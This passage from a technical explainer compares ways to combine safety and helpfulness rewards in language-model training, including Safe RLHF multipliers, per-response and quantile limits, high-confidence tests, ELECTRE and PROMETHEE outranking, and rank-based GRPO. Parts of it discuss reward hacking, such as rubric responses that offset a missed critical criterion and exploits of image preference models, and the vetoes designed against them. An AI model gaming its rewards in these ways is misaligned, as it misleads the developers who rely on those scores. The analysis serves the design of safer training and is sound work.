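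Safe RLHF's software has another small dependence on scale. It splits the KL penalty between the reward and the cost, which gives the penalty a weight of β(1+λ)/2 relative to the reward. Scaling up the costs leads to a smaller multiplier λ, which weakens the KL penalty.

### Dangerous responses behind a safe average

Suppose a policy produces 99 responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50. The average cost is −0.49, so the policy meets a limit of zero because the safe responses offset the dangerous one.

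The multiplier can make this worse. If harmless prompts keep the average below the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero for every prompt, including the dangerous ones. On the question about cleaning products, the gas instructions score higher than the careful answer once the multiplier falls below 0.5. Adding harmless prompts to the training mix can therefore reverse the ranking of two responses to another prompt.

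*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In one experiment, the initial model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost made it no safer.

Developers can limit a quantity other than the average. The table shows four limits applied to the 100 responses, before and after doubling only the positive cost.

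| Limit | Original value | Met? | Value with 50 doubled to 100 | Met? |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.49 | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| No cost above 0 | 1 response | No | 1 response | No |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 0 | 9.2 | No | 19.2 | No |
| At most 1% of costs above 0 | 1% | Yes | 1% | Yes |

None of these results would change if every cost tripled. The second and fourth limits depend only on which responses score above zero, so even an uneven stretching of the scores wouldn't affect them, as long as zero stayed fixed. However, they treat a cost of 0.1 the same as a cost of 50.

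Peng and colleagues chose the second limit, which sets a safety threshold for each response. Their method replaces c with max(c, 0) in the Lagrangian, so a very safe response cannot offset a dangerous one. The multiplier never falls, but they cap it to keep training under control. Once it reaches the cap, enough extra helpfulness can again make up for a small violation.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
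|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | Limit on every response | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | Limit on every response | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The problem is clearest in the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, whose average cost was far below zero even though almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. The new method also scored higher on helpfulness than Safe RLHF with both starting models. GPT-4's figures come partly from different prompts, but they are so much lower that the cost model's percentages are probably too high for both methods.

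Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, look at the whole distribution of costs. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a policy's responses doesn't exceed. Their constraint compares the trained policy with the reference policy at every q:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights w(q) set how much each part of the distribution counts. Putting all the weight on the highest values of q makes the constraint limit only the worst responses. The constraint compares two policies, so adding the same constant to every cost does not change it, but κ is in the cost model's units and therefore depends on that model's scale.

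The formula counts only decreases in cost. Suppose every response from the reference policy has a cost of 0, and the trained policy produces 99 responses at −11 and one at 50. With equal weights, the left side is 10.89, which satisfies the researchers' setting of κ = 10 even though the highest cost has risen from 0 to 50. They acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if costs don't rise at any q.

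In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 97% of responses as safe when training was weighted toward the worst responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for equal weights. Limiting a single point of the distribution gave 88%, with large differences between runs. The version weighted toward the worst responses had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and won fewer comparisons on helpfulness, a trade-off it was designed to make. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated that version's response less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

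A limit on the probability of violation is the easiest to state. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) give each response a cost of 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is then the violation rate, and a limit of 0.01 allows violations in 1% of responses. This limit doesn't depend on an arbitrary scale, because the costs are fixed at 0 and 1. The researchers tested the method on a grid game, automated driving and mathematics, where software can check the rules. With a learned safety model, someone still has to decide which scores count as violations.

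### A multiplier that keeps moving

The order of two responses can change as the multiplier changes. In the running example, A's total is 3.0 − 0.5λ and B's is 1.0 + 0.5λ. Safe RLHF's first round started with a multiplier of 1, at which A would lead by 2.5 to 1.5. If the average cost stayed above the limit until the multiplier reached 3, B would then lead by 2.5 to 1.5. Training would first reinforce A over B and later B over A, even though the responses and both models' scores stayed the same.

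Some of this is the search for the right weight, and it does no lasting harm if the multiplier converges. But the policy keeps what it learned in the meantime, and a multiplier that overshoots can push it towards refusals that later updates have to undo.

Pandit and colleagues avoid the search by using a fixed weight and applying it only when the average cost is over the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\, 0\big)$$

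At the optimum, the penalty can't exceed the reward gained by breaking the limit. If rewards lie between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, so a penalty weight of 2R/ε keeps the average cost at most ε above the limit. The paper's theorem uses a weight of R/ε, which is enough if rewards are never negative.

Unlike the Lagrangian method, a fixed weight is not scale-invariant. In the running example, any weight above 2 enforces the limit exactly. If the costs were half as large, the weight would have to be above 4, and with a weight of 3 the policy would answer A 62% of the time. Pandit and colleagues' costs are probabilities, so their scale can't drift in this way. Their method can still reorder responses, because the weight jumps between 0 and λ as the average crosses the limit.

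In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model beat Safe RLHF 677 to 455 on harmlessness and 602 to 503 on helpfulness. They changed both the cost model and the penalty, so it isn't clear which change caused the improvement.

Girgis and colleagues show that if GRPO combines the reward and costs before dividing by the group's standard deviation, that divisor depends on all the multipliers. Raising one multiplier therefore also changes how strongly the reward and the other constraints affect training. To avoid this, they normalise each component within the group before combining them, as GDPO does, and report more stable training and better adherence to the limits.

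This brings back GDPO's weakness that a third response can reverse the order of two others. The researchers acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective.

A developer can also find the multiplier once and keep it fixed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this without retraining the policy. It reduces the constrained problem to a search for a single number, the multiplier λ, and then chooses among sampled responses using r − λc, which is an ordinary weighted sum because λ is fixed. For best-of-n selection, the result corresponds to the solution of the problem with a limit on expected cost, but the method is only a heuristic when used to steer the policy token by token.

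### High-confidence guarantees

Even a simple average limit can fail at deployment, because training estimates the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that a policy must pass before release. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, first sets some prompts aside. It trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to be at most τ. It then scores the trained policy's responses to m prompts it had set aside and computes an upper bound on the true average:

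$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar c$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t distribution. If U is at most τ, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep using the earlier model. The probability of returning a policy whose true average cost is above τ is at most δ.

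For example, with 4,000 test responses, a standard deviation of 10, δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, the margin is about 0.20, so a policy with an average cost of −0.30 passes and one with −0.15 fails.

The researchers ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, and none returned an unsafe policy. This is consistent with the guarantee, but a true failure rate of 9.5% would also produce no failures in 30 trials about one time in 20. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether it would reject a bad one.

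In a second experiment, Llama3.2-3B was trained once with each method at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). High-Confidence Safe RLHF met all five, but Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred High-Confidence Safe RLHF's responses to Safe RLHF's by 46% to 29% on harmlessness and 55% to 30% on helpfulness; the rest were ties.

The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of responses. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training, which would be false if attackers reworded their requests.

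The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, and its larger assumption is that a score of zero separates safe from harmful. Chittepu and colleagues left out Safe RLHF's label terms and trained a plain Bradley-Terry model, so nothing in the training data fixes that zero. If training had produced scores five points lower, a policy that had failed with an average of 3 would pass with an average of −2, and the proof would still apply.

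A bound on the average also lets many safe responses offset a few dangerous ones. With 4,000 responses in the same proportions as before (99% at −1 and 1% at 50), U is about −0.39, so the policy passes with high confidence even though one response in a hundred is dangerous.

Two papers offer guarantees about training itself. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses no learned reward models and proves that its algorithms converge at a known rate to the best policy within the limits. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that methods of this kind also run altered versions of the policy to collect human feedback, which may break the limits even if the final policy doesn't. With high probability, its algorithm keeps every policy it runs during training within the limits.

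## Outranking, veto and rank-based rules

A limit on average harm lets safe responses offset a dangerous one. Outranking rules instead apply a limit to each pair of responses, so one can't beat the other if its safety score is too much lower. These rules never add safety and helpfulness scores together, but their thresholds are still in each reward model's units, and they sometimes leave two responses unranked. Rules that use only ranks don't depend on those units, but they allow rank reversal.

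### How ELECTRE compares two responses

ELECTRE dates from the 1960s. For each ordered pair of options, the analyst tests whether a is at least as good as b. If it is, a outranks b. The analyst first chooses weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, a required level of agreement λ, and a veto threshold $v_k$ for any criterion that needs one. The basic version has three steps:

1. Add up the weights of the criteria on which a scores at least as high as b. This sum is the concordance:

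$$C(a,b) = \sum_{k:\; r_k(a) \ge r_k(b)} w_k$$

2. Check the discordance, which is a's deficit $r_k(b) - r_k(a)$ on each remaining criterion. A deficit of $v_k$ or more triggers the veto.
3. Accept that a outranks b if C(a,b) is at least λ and no criterion triggers a veto.

The analyst then tests whether b outranks a. If a outranks b but b does not outrank a, a is preferred. If each outranks the other, they are indifferent. If neither outranks the other, they are incomparable, which *ELECTRE-Score* (Figueira, Greco and Roy, 2019) distinguishes from a tie.

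In the running example, A scores 3.0 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, and B scores 1.0 and 1.5. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, the required agreement is 0.6, and the safety veto threshold is 0.8.

| Test | Concordance | Safety deficit | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A outranks B | 0.6 | 1.0 | Veto |
| B outranks A | 0.4 | None | Too little agreement |
| A outranks B, safety scores halved | 0.6 | 0.5 | Accepted |
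| B outranks A, safety scores halved | 0.4 | None | Too little agreement |

With the original scores, A and B are incomparable. Multiplying both safety scores by any factor below 0.8, such as 0.5, removes the veto and makes A preferred. Adding a constant to both safety scores changes nothing, because the veto depends only on their difference. The ELECTRE result is therefore unaffected by the arbitrary zero of a Bradley-Terry model but can change with the model's scale.

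For a well-calibrated safety model, a deficit of 0.8 means that about 69% of annotators would call the other response safer. A developer could instead set the veto threshold as a share of the score gap between two reference responses, one dangerous and one safe. If that gap is 4 points, a threshold of one fifth is 0.8 points, and tripling the safety scores would triple both the gap and the threshold.

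Later versions of ELECTRE make the veto gradual. The analyst adds a lower threshold $u_k$, and the discordance $d_k$ rises in a straight line from 0 at a deficit of $u_k$ to 1 at a deficit of $v_k$. The credibility of the claim that a outranks b is then

$$S(a,b) = C(a,b) \prod_{k:\; d_k > C(a,b)} \frac{1 - d_k}{1 - C(a,b)}$$

With a lower threshold of 0.4, the credibility that A outranks B is 0.60 when the safety scores are halved, 0.375 when they are multiplied by 0.7, and 0 at their original scale. The analyst must still choose a cutting level, the minimum credibility for accepting that A outranks B. At a cutting level of 0.6, A stops outranking B once its deficit passes 0.64.

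Scale still matters in ELECTRE because of the veto. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) give Peter Fishburn's strict 1976 definition of non-compensation, under which the preference between two options depends only on which criteria favour each, not on the size of the differences. They say pairwise methods meet this definition. ELECTRE's concordance does, but its veto doesn't. Halving the safety scores changed the result, even though helpfulness still favoured A and safety still favoured B.

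### What a veto leaves undecided

For the four answers about cleaning products, the same settings produce only one outranking relation, in which the careful answer outranks the vague warning. The safety veto stops the gas instructions from outranking any other answer, but no answer outranks them either, because safety alone has too little weight to reach the required agreement. The original ELECTRE method selects a kernel, a set in which no option outranks another and every option outside the set is outranked by one inside it. Here the kernel contains the careful answer, the refusal and the gas instructions.

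A veto can therefore stop a dangerous response from winning a comparison without making it lose. If a developer swaps the weights and adds a helpfulness veto of 3, the careful answer beats both the gas instructions and the vague warning. The careful answer and the refusal remain incomparable, so the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

A series of small safety losses can also bypass the veto. The earlier responses X, Y and Z score 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on safety and 3, 2 and 1 on helpfulness. With the original weights and veto, X beats Y and Y beats Z, because each safety deficit is only 0.4. X and Z are incomparable, because X's deficit of 0.8 triggers the veto. But a program that starts with Z and switches whenever it finds a preferred response will move to Y and then to X, even though the veto prevents X from beating Z directly.

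With three criteria, ELECTRE can produce full cycles. Suppose three options score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on equally weighted criteria. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two of the three criteria, so a required agreement of 60% gives a cycle. Requiring more than two thirds makes all three incomparable. In general, if no scores tie, a cycle of m options is impossible when the required agreement exceeds (m − 1)/m. For 16 responses, this threshold is about 94%, and any criterion with more than a sixteenth of the weight could then block a preference.

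Rank reversal appears when the analyst turns pairwise results into a ranking. A simple method scores each response by the number of responses it outranks minus the number that outrank it. With only A and B, both score 0. Adding a slightly worse version of A, with 2.0 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, puts A ahead, because A outranks it and B doesn't. Adding a slightly worse version of B instead, with 0.5 on helpfulness and 1.4 on safety, puts B ahead.

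Figueira and colleagues acknowledge that intransitive results may be quite frequent and that irrelevant options can affect the outcome. This fits Wang and Triantaphyllou's finding that two ELECTRE versions failed all three of their consistency tests. Figueira and colleagues also say that other methods do better when all criteria are numerical and precise and the decision-maker accepts trade-offs.

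### Training on an incomplete relation

GRPO needs a number for every response, but ELECTRE produces pairwise preferences and can leave some pairs undecided. A developer could train only on the pairs with a clear preference, using a method such as DPO. With the original settings, only one of the six pairs in the cleaning-products example is usable, the one that compares the careful answer with the vague warning. The gas instructions would appear in no training pair, so the policy would not be trained to avoid them.

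Treating incomparable responses as tied would give every pair a result, but if X and Z are incomparable, they would tie even though X beats Y and Y beats Z. Counting wins and losses gives every response a number, but it brings back rank reversal.

Figueira and colleagues designed ELECTRE-Score for problems where every option needs a score, for which they say ordinary ELECTRE methods are unsuitable. The analyst assigns scores to sets of reference options, then compares each new option only with those references. Each new option gets a score range. The lower end is the score of the highest-scoring reference set that the option beats, and the upper end is the score of the lowest-scoring set that beats it.

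Suppose a developer chooses three reference responses to the question about cleaning products. One scores −2 on both criteria and has an overall score of 0. Another scores 0 on both and has an overall score of 50. The best scores 5 on helpfulness and 3 on safety and has an overall score of 100. With the original weights and safety veto, the ranges are:

| Response | Beats the reference at 50? | Range |
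|---|---|---:|
| Careful answer | Yes | 50–100 |
| Gas instructions | No, because of the veto | 0–100 |
| Refusal | No, too little agreement | 0–100 |
| Vague warning | Yes | 50–100 |

Adding another candidate can't change these ranges, because the candidates are never compared with one another. A cautious developer could select by the lower end of the range and use dominance to break the tie between the careful answer and the vague warning. The veto still depends on scale, however, and choosing the references takes work. They must be responses to the same prompt if the scores come from Bradley-Terry models.

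### Vetoes in rubric-based training

Developers who train language models with rubrics often use a simpler kind of veto. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is normally those criteria's share of the total weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. For example, if the critical criterion has weight 5 and six easy ones have weight 1 each, a response that meets only the easy ones earns 0.55, while one that meets only the critical one earns 0.45.

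*CARE* (2026) prevents this by multiplying the ordinary rubric reward r(y) by the result of every check against reward hacking:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y) \prod_{j \in \text{hard constraints}} s_j(y), \qquad s_j(y) \in \{0, 1\}$$

One failed check reduces the reward to zero. *CARE* says that similar vetoes worked in earlier rubric-based training and cites Huang and colleagues, whose work includes *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, applies a veto to a blend of final-answer and rubric rewards. If the judge confirms that a response fell into a known pitfall, the response loses credit for both its answer and the rest of the rubric.

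Unlike ELECTRE's vetoes, these compare a response with a fixed standard instead of a rival. Every response gets a score, and adding another can't change whether a veto applies. A yes-or-no check also has no arbitrary scale, unlike a pass mark on a learned safety model's scores.

A hard veto also discards information, because it gives minor and severe violations the same reward. If every response in a group gets zero reward, GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. False alarms also accumulate across checks. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of ten independent checks, about 18% of faultless responses get zero reward.

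A narrower veto removes only the reward that a response may have gained by cheating. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use detectors for known ways of exploiting a Bradley-Terry model of image preferences, such as adding garbled text that nobody asked for. They normalise the preference reward over the batch to get z. With v equal to 1 if a relevant detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

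$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

A detected exploit cancels a positive preference reward but leaves a negative one unchanged. There is no bonus for avoiding the exploit, so the policy can't gain extra reward by learning to satisfy the detectors.

The remaining rewards can still make up for the exploit. Suppose a flagged image scores 1.5 on preference and 1.0 on faithfulness to the prompt, and a clean one scores 0.4 and 0.2. After the veto sets the flagged image's preference score to zero, that image still wins by 1.0 to 0.6. The veto's zero point is also the batch average, so it depends on the other images. Such a veto may be acceptable for garbled text, but it would be too weak for a serious safety failure.

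The full training method raised the image model FLUX.2-dev by 69 points and Ideogram-4 by about 20 on a public leaderboard based on human votes. The method also included new reward data, rules for when each reward applies, and an average of several trained models, so these gains don't measure the effect of the veto alone.

### PROMETHEE's net flows

PROMETHEE also compares options in pairs, but it combines the results into a number. For each criterion, the analyst chooses a function $p_k$ that turns a lead into a degree of preference from 0 to 1. The overall preference for a over b is

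$$p(a,b) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k\big(r_k(a) - r_k(b)\big)$$

With n options, the positive flow is a's average preference over the others, and the negative flow is their average preference over a:

$$\phi^{+}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{x \ne a} p(a,x), \qquad \phi^{-}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{x \ne a} p(x,a), \qquad \phi(a) = \phi^{+}(a) - \phi^{-}(a)$$

PROMETHEE I compares the two flows separately and can leave options incomparable. PROMETHEE II ranks all the options by the net flow φ.

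The simplest preference function, called the usual one, gives 1 for any lead and 0 otherwise. It ignores the size of the lead, so multiplying the safety scores by a positive number has no effect. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, the net flows for the cleaning-products answers are:

| Response | All four responses | Without the vague warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful answer | **0.33** | 0.00 |
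| Gas instructions | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| Refusal | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Vague warning | −0.33 | – |

When the policy does not produce the vague warning, the gas instructions win. The vague warning is worse than the careful answer on both criteria, so it can never win. But its presence gives the careful answer an extra victory on each criterion, while the gas instructions gain one only on helpfulness.

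Other preference functions can prevent the reversal. Suppose the preference rises in a straight line with the lead until it reaches 1 at a threshold $t_k$. If no lead in the candidate set exceeds its threshold, the formula simplifies to

$$\phi(a) - \phi(b) = \frac{n}{n-1} \sum_k \frac{w_k}{t_k}\big(r_k(a) - r_k(b)\big)$$

This is a weighted sum with effective weights $w_k/t_k$, so a third response can't change the order of two others as long as all leads stay within the thresholds. With both thresholds at 10, the careful answer beats the gas instructions whether or not the vague warning is present. But the thresholds are in the models' units, so rescaling a model's scores can change the result. In the running example, A beats B with these settings unless the safety scores are multiplied by 3 or more. Very small thresholds remove the dependence on scale but allow reversals, while very large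 ones prevent reversals but keep the dependence on scale, as Sen's theorem would suggest.

PROMETHEE II ranks options by net flow, a single number for each option, so a single ranking can't contain a cycle. Scoring the options two at a time can still produce a cycle. With the "usual" preference function, the three options that cycle under ELECTRE form the same cycle when scored in pairs, but all three tie when scored together.

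Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, used PROMETHEE II to rank finished language models rather than to train one. These models convert text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. They treated each benchmark dataset as a criterion and paired each of five ranking methods, including TOPSIS and two versions of PROMETHEE II, with each of three ways of choosing weights. Only a small group of models ranked highly under all 15 combinations and when the selection of datasets changed. A developer could test a choice of response in the same way and send it to a human reviewer if the winner depends on the rule.

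Such disagreement is probably most common for responses with unbalanced scores. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on invented data for ten countries and found that most gave similar rankings. Apart from methods that derive weights from the data, the rankings differed mainly for countries with unbalanced scores. The gas instructions are similarly unbalanced, with the highest helpfulness and the lowest safety.

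### Averaging ranks

With the usual preference function and no ties, PROMETHEE II is a weighted average of ranks. If response a is in position $\rho_k(a)$ on criterion k, counting from 1 for the best, its net flow is

$$\phi(a) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{n + 1 - 2\rho_k(a)}{n - 1}$$

Averaging ranks with equal weights gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point from each voter for every candidate ranked below it. Averaging ranks therefore allows the same reversal as in the cleaning-products table.

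Ranking also discards the size of each difference. Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*, tested how much this matters when selecting videos with sound. One reward model scored how well the video matched the prompt, and another how well the sound and picture were synchronised. They used best-of-n selection with 5 or 10 samples, and an evolutionary search that repeatedly copies the best samples with small changes. The table gives the average improvement over a single unselected sample on seven measures, for two video generators.

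| Rule | JavisDiT, best-of-n | JavisDiT, search | MMDisCo, best-of-n | MMDisCo, search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of ranks | 21.06% | 24.30% | 29.51% | 36.19% |
| Min-max scaling | 22.32% | 26.55% | 29.84% | 37.61% |
| Weighted sum | 23.33% | 27.88% | 27.69% | 43.22% |
| Z-scores | 23.44% | 28.47% | 32.13% | 46.80% |
| Scales learned during use | 23.81% | 28.67% | 30.90% | 46.36% |

The sum of ranks came last in three of the four comparisons. With MMDisCo, it trailed z-scores by 2.6 percentage points under best-of-n and by 10.6 under the evolutionary search. Errors have more chance to accumulate in a repeated search, and the near-copies it creates may also distort the ranks, though Jung and colleagues didn't test that. Two of the seven measures are the rewards used for selection, and none concerns safety. The experiment is evidence that the size of a difference contains useful information,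 but it doesn't show that z-scores are safer.

### Ranks as a training signal

Ranks can also replace raw rewards in GRPO. *G3PO* (2026) ranks responses lexicographically, first by a reward that software can check, such as a correct answer, and then by the score of a model that judges the reasoning. A response in position $\rho$ in a group of G gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - (\rho - 1)\,\frac{4}{G - 1}$$

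The best response gets 2 and the worst −2, and tied responses share their average rank. Because the order is lexicographic, changing the scale of either reward has no effect, and adding a third response can't reverse the order of two others. But adding a response can change whether training encourages or discourages another. If seven of eight answers are correct and no two tie, the lowest-ranked correct answer gets −1.43. If the first criterion were safety and all eight responses were dangerous to different degrees, the least dangerous one would still get 2.

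Other methods use comparisons only to refine a primary reward. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge ranks the responses that have passed a check. Each response's extra reward is its share of wins against the others minus the group's average share, with a tie counting as half a win. This is a rescaled Borda count with one voter. If one response ranks first, two tie for second and one comes last, the shares are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the extra rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

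In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software-engineering agent compares pairs of its own attempts at a task and labels each preference slight, clear or strong. It compares passing attempts only with other passing attempts, and failed attempts only with other failed ones. The method fits Bradley-Terry scores to the wins and losses, weighted by the labels, and limits the resulting rewards to preserve the gap between passing and failing. Like a safety threshold, this limit prevents a failed attempt's other qualities from making up for the failure.

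The method in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) ranks programs separately on each hidden test problem and averages the resulting rewards. Each ranking works like a ballot, so a problem doesn't count for more because its scores are large. The method also gives the top program on each problem a disproportionately large reward, so that many copies of a mediocre program are less likely to dominate training.

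### What GRPO optimises when rewards depend on the group

A rank depends on the other responses, which changes what GRPO optimises. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, published in November 2026, analyses the version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect and ext(y) the total reward that the other responses in its group can expect. In a group of K responses, GRPO on average favours responses with a high value of

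$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

Maximising the group's average reward would require adding ext(y) in full. GRPO instead subtracts a share of it, which rewards a response for lowering the scores of the others. With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every response and so has no effect.

The shares of wins in a group of K responses always add up to K/2, so the group's average reward is always 1/2 and can't show whether the policy is improving. Any gain in one response's share lowers the others' shares by the same total, which turns the formula above into own(y) multiplied by K/(K − 1), plus a constant. GRPO therefore still pushes the policy towards responses that beat its other responses, but more strongly.

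The extra factor matters when a developer adds a win share to an ordinary reward. The win share counts double in groups of two, a third more in groups of four and about 7% more in groups of 16, so changing the group size changes its effective weight even if the stated weights stay the same.

The paper's corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, which suits rewards for diversity. In a test with two samples per question, GRPO raised a model's squared error in matching the spread of human survey answers from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. But if the reward consists only of win shares, removing a response never changes the group's average, so Team-GRPO gives every response an advantage of exactly zero. Training on ranks therefore only makes sense if the developer wants responses to compete.

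With a single criterion, that competition always favours the response with the highest score, but with several criteria, the favoured response may change as the policy changes. Suppose the policy produces the three responses that beat one another in a cycle 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Averaged over the criteria, their wins minus losses against the policy's other responses are 0.07, −0.17 and 0.10, so training favours the third response most. Once the third is common, the second does best because it beats the third, and once the second is common, the first does best for the same reason. The researchers prove that when part of the reward only moves credit from one response to another in this way, GRPO's update isn't the gradient of any fixed objective.

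GDPO's normalised scores also sum to zero within each group, so they don't define a fixed objective for the group either. In both cases, a response's value depends on what else the policy currently produces. As the policy produces fewer unsafe responses, a response with a given level of safety outranks fewer of the others, and the trade-off between safety and helpfulness shifts even though the developer has changed nothing.

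### Ranking against every possible policy

Ranks are stable if the set of alternatives is fixed, as it is when Alamdari and colleagues rank each policy against all possible policies. Listing every policy would be impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. Alamdari and colleagues instead represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies form a geometric shape. Each person scores a policy by the share of the shape's volume that contains policies they rank lower, and adding up these scores gives a version of the Borda count.

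They also adapt a voting idea called the proportional veto core, in which a group with x% of the voters can veto x% of the alternatives. If a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model replaced the voters, each would have half the votes, and any surviving policy would have to be roughly in the better half of all policies on both criteria.

This veto is weak when there are many criteria. With four criteria, safety could rule out only the worst quarter of policies. A developer could give safety three of the four votes, which would rule out the worst three quarters. A larger problem for language models is that the method counts all possible policies equally, and almost all of them produce gibberish. A policy could be safer than most of these and still give instructions for making toxic gas.
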